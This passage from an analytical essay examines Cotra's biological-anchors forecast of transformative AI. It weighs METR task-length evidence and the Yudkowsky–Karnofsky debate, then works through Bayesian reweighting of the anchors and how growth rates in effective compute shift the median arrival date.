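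METR's task length describes what a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon describes the length of the attempts it learned from in training. The short-horizon anchor predicts that a model can acquire long-task abilities mostly from short attempts, not that transformative AI will manage only short tasks.

On that reading, the measurements favour the short horizon. Most of the compute used to train language models has gone to predicting the next word. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute, which implies that its share was small before then. A few long attempts barely raise the average length. If one attempt in 10,000 lasts an hour and the rest last a second, the mean is 1.4 seconds. So if a model trained in roughly this way can do half a day's programming, the link between the length of a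 task and the length of the attempts needed to learn it is much weaker than Cotra feared.

Her formula shows why the compute totals alone can't settle this. In August 2026, she guessed that a leading model performs about 4e11 FLOP per token, which would mean it uses about 2e11 parameters at a time. At a human reading speed of two or three tokens a second, that is 1e12 FLOP per second. If every attempt lasted twelve hours, the formula would give about 8e28 FLOP, which is sixty times the estimate for a leading 2026 run but well below that run's 2020-equivalent compute. The total would look the same whether developers had shortened the horizon or only improved their algorithms.

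In 2021, Cotra said that a game which takes a person hours would be a good test, and models have since finished some. In June 2026, Claude Fable completed *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. At 1e15 FLOP per second, a child's brain performs 1.8e20 FLOP in that time. At 4e11 FLOP per token, the model could process 450 million tokens with the same compute. Cotra thought it had probably learned the game more efficiently than a ten-year-old would. But *Pokémon* is an old game that people have written about at length, and models did much worse at *Slay the Spire*, a card game. Even with software built for that game, one project won 6 of 10 games at the easiest setting and none of 21 two levels up.

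The task lengths are also less certain than they look. Ryan Greenblatt estimated in March 2026 that models could succeed half the time at software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, if the tasks were easy to check and needed no new ideas. His Redwood Research post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains that a model can write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes until it passes them. His estimated task length was far shorter for 90 percent reliability. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap is widening. Epoch AI tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own work in November 2026, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

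Greenblatt's explanation suggests that longer horizons could still matter where feedback is slow. Tests turn a year-long project into thousands of short attempts with immediate feedback. Models remain weak at judgement, such as choosing which research idea to pursue, where feedback arrives late and is hard to interpret. He found this ability improving substantially more slowly than others. Cotra likewise judged that no AI was close to organising a hundred-guest wedding by itself. A forecaster who adds weight to the short horizon should take most of it from the long horizon and leave the medium horizon roughly where it was, because short attempts are worst at teaching the abilities models still lack.

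### Whether the anchors bear on AI at all

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in 2021. He argued that the resources one method uses don't show how much a different method would need. In the 1980s, Hans Moravec had used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI, and was wrong to think that a computer as fast as a brain would be enough. Yudkowsky expected Cotra's figures for parameters, training examples and FLOP to be "wildly inapplicable" to the first design that worked, which he thought might not even be entirely a neural network. He also suspected that her median of 2050 was based more on psychology than on biology, citing a half-joking law that forecasters always place strong AI thirty years ahead.

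Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the anchors bound the date rather than pinpoint it. If scaling up 2020 methods would eventually work, however wastefully, then by the time a developer can afford to do it, somebody will probably have built transformative AI that way or more cheaply. The method that comes first doesn't have to resemble any anchor. Karnofsky also thought Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI between 2010 and 2020 was impressive compared with the common view that it was nowhere near.

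The bounding argument depends on the brute-force route working, which Yudkowsky denied. He expected a GPT-style network scaled up to brain size to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. That prediction was wrong, which is good evidence that the brute-force route works, as Karnofsky needed. Yudkowsky was still right that 2050 was too late, but he expected a new method to arrive before the old one succeeded, while Alexander thinks the old one succeeded early.

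Karnofsky's defence also changes the purpose of the weights. If the anchors only set a latest plausible date, what matters most is the probability that some anchor's compute is enough. The division of weight among the lower-compute anchors then matters less, because an unforeseen method could need less compute than any of them. But Cotra treated her result as a rough central estimate. She thought it probably overstated the chance of transformative AI in the near term, when data and testing would hold developers back, and understated it in the long term, when a different route was likely.

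A 2026 rejoinder to Alexander's retrospective criticized the averaging of the anchors. The writer accepted that a forecaster who is unsure which of several situations holds can average them, but only if each estimate describes a situation that might be real. In the writer's view, the evolution anchor failed this test because the computation performed by nematodes has no bearing on how people evolved. The writer added that such an irrelevant anchor should make readers distrust the process that produced the others. Alexander's point that the extremes cancel out doesn't answer this objection, on the writer's view, just as an economist's forecast of 2.5 percent growth isn't more credible because a wild scenario of collapse balances a wild scenario of abundance.

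The rejoinder is right that errors can cancel. The middle of a range can stay the same even when the ends are badly wrong, so the stability of Cotra's median is not evidence that her anchors are sound. The criticism of the nematodes is weaker, since Cotra used evolution as a soft upper limit on the compute a search would need and never claimed that each worm contributed to the human brain. Roodman had already objected to averaging, but he wanted the frameworks reconciled, whereas the rejoinder suggests they may not be worth reconciling.

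The writer also argued that reasoning models, which improve when they spend more compute on each answer, were the kind of new method Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander sees them as a bend in one trend, and a reader who agreed with him noted that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person. Either way, training compute has become a less complete measure of what a model can do, and all six anchors are amounts of training compute.

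How badly the forecast failed depends on whether readers judge it by its median date or by the probabilities it assigned. A friend of Cotra's pointed out that she had never put the chance of an early arrival near zero. If she gave a 10 percent chance to transformative AI arriving in the decade to 2036 and a rival gave 40 percent, its arrival in that decade would favour the rival by a likelihood ratio of 4. That difference is real but much smaller than the gap between their median dates suggests.

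Forecasters who adopted Cotra's framework have mostly kept effective compute and dropped the biological anchors. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, first used METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete to estimate the compute required for an AI that could replace a company's programmers. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) adds evidence from how much AI speeds up coding and how much revenue it earns. This approach avoids estimating how much a brain or a worm computes, but its compute requirement depends on how far results on well-defined software tasks carry over to other work.

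## A worked example of changing the weights

A forecaster who keeps Cotra's anchors needs a way to turn opinions about brains and evolution into percentages. Under Bayes' rule,

new weight ∝ old weight × likelihood ratio

and the forecaster then rescales the new weights to total 100 percent. In the example below, each likelihood ratio compares an anchor with the medium horizon, so a ratio of 2 means that an answer is twice as probable if that anchor is right as if the medium-horizon anchor is. Only the comparison matters, so doubling every ratio would change nothing.

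Nobody has measured these ratios. They are illustrative guesses, and a forecaster who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the sums.

### Easy gains and hard gains

Suppose first that a forecaster concludes that intelligence is easy to improve near human level. This weakens the argument that the lifetime anchor is too low because AI would otherwise have been profitable by 2020. Developers would also need to repeat less of evolution's search.

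| Anchor | 2020 weight | Ratio if gains are easy | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5 | 2 | 10 | 10% |
| Short horizon | 20 | 1.5 | 30 | 30% |
| Genome | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 30 | 1 | 30 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 15 | 0.7 | 10.5 | 10% |
| Evolution | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 5% |
| None of them | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 5% |
| Total | 100 | | 100.5 | 100% |

The combined weight on the three anchors that require the least compute rises from 35 percent to 50. If the forecaster concludes instead that each gain requires much more compute than the last, the ratios shift weight toward the anchors that require the most compute.

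| Anchor | 2020 weight | Ratio if gains are hard | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2% |
| Short horizon | 20 | 0.7 | 14 | 13% |
| Genome | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Medium horizon | 30 | 1 | 30 | 27% |
| Long horizon | 15 | 1.4 | 21 | 19% |
| Evolution | 10 | 1.7 | 17 | 16% |
| None of them | 10 | 1.5 | 15 | 14% |
| Total | 100 | | 109.5 | 100% |

The same three anchors now have 24 percent. The medium horizon falls from 30 to 27 percent even though its ratio is 1, because the products add up to 109.5 and rescaling shrinks all of them.

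A forecaster can check whether two such sets of ratios are consistent by averaging the two sets of new weights according to how likely each answer is. The average should equal the starting weights, because the forecaster hasn't yet decided whether gains are easy. With a 45 percent chance that they are, the average comes within 1.5 points of the 2020 weight for every anchor. It can't match exactly, because the genome and medium-horizon anchors fall slightly in both tables, and an answer and its opposite can't both be evidence against an anchor. The error is small enough to ignore here, but the ratios would need changing if it were ten points.

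A forecaster who leans one way can use the same averaging. Someone 70 percent sure that gains are easy should put 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 24, or about 42 percent, on the three low-compute anchors. This separates doubt about whether a claim is true from doubt about how much it matters if it is. *Analogies and General Priors on Intelligence*, part of a project that maps the arguments about risks from advanced AI, also separates the two. Experts can assess whether intelligence rose quickly during human evolution, but what that implies for AI is much less certain.

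### Adding brain design and genome size

Suppose the forecaster who thinks gains are easy also concludes that the brain is mostly one general learner, and that the small genome left evolution little room to build in knowledge. Each of these three answers has its own ratios. The second-to-last column shows the weights after multiplying all the ratios, and the last column shows them with a correction.

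| Anchor | Ratio for brain design | Ratio for genome size | Weight if multiplied | Weight if corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2 | 1.5 | 23% | 16% |
| Short horizon | 1.3 | 1.2 | 36% | 34% |
| Genome | 1 | 1 | 8% | 9% |
| Medium horizon | 1 | 1.1 | 25% | 28% |
| Long horizon | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3% | 6% |
| Evolution | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2% | 3% |
| None of them | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3% | 4% |

Multiplying the ratios raises the weight on the lifetime anchor from 5 to 23 percent and cuts the weight on the long-horizon anchor from 15 to 3 percent. Each of the three answers has a modest effect by itself, with ratios of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 for the long-horizon anchor. Their product is 0.29, which would be right only if each answer were independent evidence.

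The evidence from brain design overlaps with the evidence from genome size, because both bear on how much a person learns and how much they inherit. A forecaster might use either one to conclude that developers have little inherited structure to reproduce. A forecaster who has already drawn that conclusion from brain design learns much less by drawing it again from genome size.

*Analogies and General Priors on Intelligence* uses a naive Bayes classifier to estimate whether gains near human level are easy, combining evidence from human evolution, machine learning, culture, the history of AI and the brain. The classifier assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the answer is known, so it can count overlapping evidence twice. For example, the evidence about the brain includes both the small genome and the apparent uniformity of the cortex, and each counts because it suggests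 a simple design. Suppose each of these facts is twice as probable if gains are easy as if they are hard. Starting from even odds, multiplying gives odds of 4 to 1 that gains are easy, or 80 percent. If the second fact adds no information beyond the first, the right figure is 2 to 1, or 67 percent.

A forecaster who uses the cortex and the genome both to decide that gains are easy and to move the anchors counts the same evidence more than once. The easiest way to avoid this is to use each piece of evidence for only one question. Neuron counts, test scores and the fossil record can be used to judge whether gains are easy, the cortex experiments to judge brain design, and the information limit to answer the question about the genome.

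Some overlap between brain design and genome size will remain. The exact rule is to multiply by the brain-design ratio, then by a genome ratio that assumes the answer on brain design is already known. Few people could give that second ratio directly, so a rough substitute is to estimate the two ratios separately, multiply them and take the square root. This gives √(2 × 1.5) ≈ 1.7 for the lifetime anchor and √(0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.65 for the long horizon. If the two ratios were identical, this method would count them once, which is correct when both answers rest entirely on the same evidence.

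With the correction, the three low-compute anchors have 59 percent of the weight, compared with 67 percent if the forecaster simply multiplies. The square root assumes complete overlap. If about half of the genome evidence is new, a power of 0.75 is a reasonable compromise and gives them 63 percent.

Another approach gives a similar result. The genome ratios in the table are stronger than the information limit justifies, because they include the inference that a small genome means a simple brain. The limit alone supports raising the weights on the short and medium horizons by about a tenth and cutting the weight on the long horizon by a third. Applying only those changes and the full brain-design ratios puts 62 percent of the weight on the three low-compute anchors. So double counting adds between four and eight percentage points here. It would add more if the forecaster multiplied more overlapping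 answers.

### Removing compute that has already failed

The remaining evidence is that nobody has yet trained transformative AI. The largest runs of 2026 used roughly 1e30 to 1e31 FLOP in 2020-equivalent compute, and the example uses the lower figure because developers need time to learn how to use the compute they can afford. As before, each anchor's distribution is log-normal with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. With the 2020 weights, the median requirement is 7e34 FLOP, close to Cotra's.

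Removing every requirement below 1e30 FLOP takes away most of the lifetime anchor's distribution and nearly a third of the short horizon's. After rescaling, the corrected weights become 3 percent for the lifetime anchor, 31 for the short horizon, 11 for the genome anchor, 37 for the medium horizon, 8 for the long horizon, 4 for evolution and 5 for none of them. (They add up to 99 because of rounding.)

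The lifetime anchor, which gained most from the three answers, loses most here and ends below its original 5 percent, although the forecaster accepted every argument in its favour. The three low-compute anchors together have 46 percent, well above the 27 percent they would have if the same elimination were applied to the 2020 weights.

A sharp cut at 1e30 FLOP is harsh because it treats every smaller requirement as fully tested. Cotra's 2020 discount faded out over four orders of magnitude. A similar fade between 1e26 and 1e30 FLOP would leave the lifetime anchor with a weight of about 9 percent instead of 3. Anyone who thinks developers have been slow to discover what their compute can do should prefer the fade.

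### From weights to dates

A change in the median requirement becomes a change in date through the growth rate of effective compute:

shift in years = change in log₁₀(median requirement) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

Astral Codex Ten gives two annual growth rates, the 3.6-fold that Cotra expected and the 10.7-fold that Epoch AI's data showed. These equal about 0.56 and 1.03 orders of magnitude a year. Both calculations below start from 1e30 FLOP in December 2026 and exclude requirements below that amount. They also treat "none of them" as meaning that human-level AI never arrives, as Cotra did for this century.

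| Weights | Median requirement | Chance that 1e32 FLOP is enough | Median date, 3.6-fold growth | Median date, 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains are hard | 6e36 | 10% | 2039 | 2033 |
| 2020 weights | 3e35 | 15% | 2036 | 2032 |
| Gains are easy | 2e34 | 21% | 2034 | 2031 |
| All three answers, corrected | 6e33 | 26% | 2033 | 2030 |
| All three answers, multiplied | 2e33 | 30% | 2032 | 2030 |

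Compared with the 2020 weights, accepting all three answers brings the median date forward by about three years at the slower rate and less than two at the faster one. Deciding that gains are hard delays it by 2.4 years at the slower rate and 1.3 at the faster one.

The slower rate dates from 2020 but is still plausible. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the training compute of leading language models. Training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely. If spending stopped rising, training compute would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which improves by 49 percent a year. Combined with threefold annual algorithmic progress, effective compute would then grow about 4.5-fold a year.

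### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time, with the 2020 weights as the starting point except in the last two rows, moves the median date by these amounts:

| Change | At 3.6-fold growth | At 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Gains hard → gains easy | 4.5 years | 2.4 years |
| Present 2020-equivalent compute, 8e28 → 1e33 FLOP | 4.1 years | 2.2 years |
| Adding brain design and genome size to easy gains, corrected | 1.0 year | 0.5 years |
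| Multiplying those answers instead of correcting for overlap | 0.8 years | 0.4 years |

Switching between the two growth rates moves the date by 4.5 years, as much as reversing the answer on gains does at the slower rate. At the faster rate, the choice of growth rate matters more than any of the weights. Correcting for double counting moves the median date by less than a year, but it is worth doing because it takes no extra effort.

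The largest uncertainty in the growth rate is algorithmic progress, for which Epoch AI's 80 percent interval runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year. If real compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the median is 6.4 years away at the low end of that interval and 2.4 years away at the high end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three other estimates, all between about 3-fold and 4-fold a year. Growth in real compute is much better known. Epoch AI gives a range of 4-fold to 6-fold a year for language models, and with threefold algorithmic progress the median differs by only about eight months across that range.

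The estimate of present compute affects the forecast date less than its uncertainty suggests. Raising the estimate a thousandfold, from 1e30 to 1e33 FLOP, brings the date forward by 2.7 years at the slower rate, not the more than five years that the extra compute alone would imply. The effect is smaller because the extra compute has also failed to produce transformative AI, which rules out more of the small requirements and raises the median requirement from 3e35 to 1e37 FLOP. A forecaster who raises the estimate of algorithmic progress since 2020 without repeating this elimination will get a date that is too early.

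The weights matter more when growth is slow. Hadshar used superforecasters' figures for prices and spending, which imply that the compute in the largest training run grows only about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, if algorithms stopped improving, the difference between hard and easy gains would amount to about 23 years. Hadshar warns that Cotra's model is very sensitive to the distribution of requirements, and that even the superforecasters' figures are consistent with very short timelines if the requirement is low enough.

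Astral Codex Ten's claim that the anchors hardly matter depends on the highest and lowest anchors cancelling out. That doesn't happen here, because deciding whether gains are easy or hard moves weight in one direction along the whole list. Before elimination, the medians for easy and hard gains are almost three orders of magnitude apart.

For decisions about the next few years, the weights affect the forecast more than the median dates suggest. Depending on the weights, the chance that 1e32 FLOP is enough ranges from 10 percent if gains are hard to 26 percent with all three answers corrected. Developers would reach that amount in late 2028 at the faster growth rate and in mid-2030 at the slower one, but the growth rate doesn't change the chance that it is enough.
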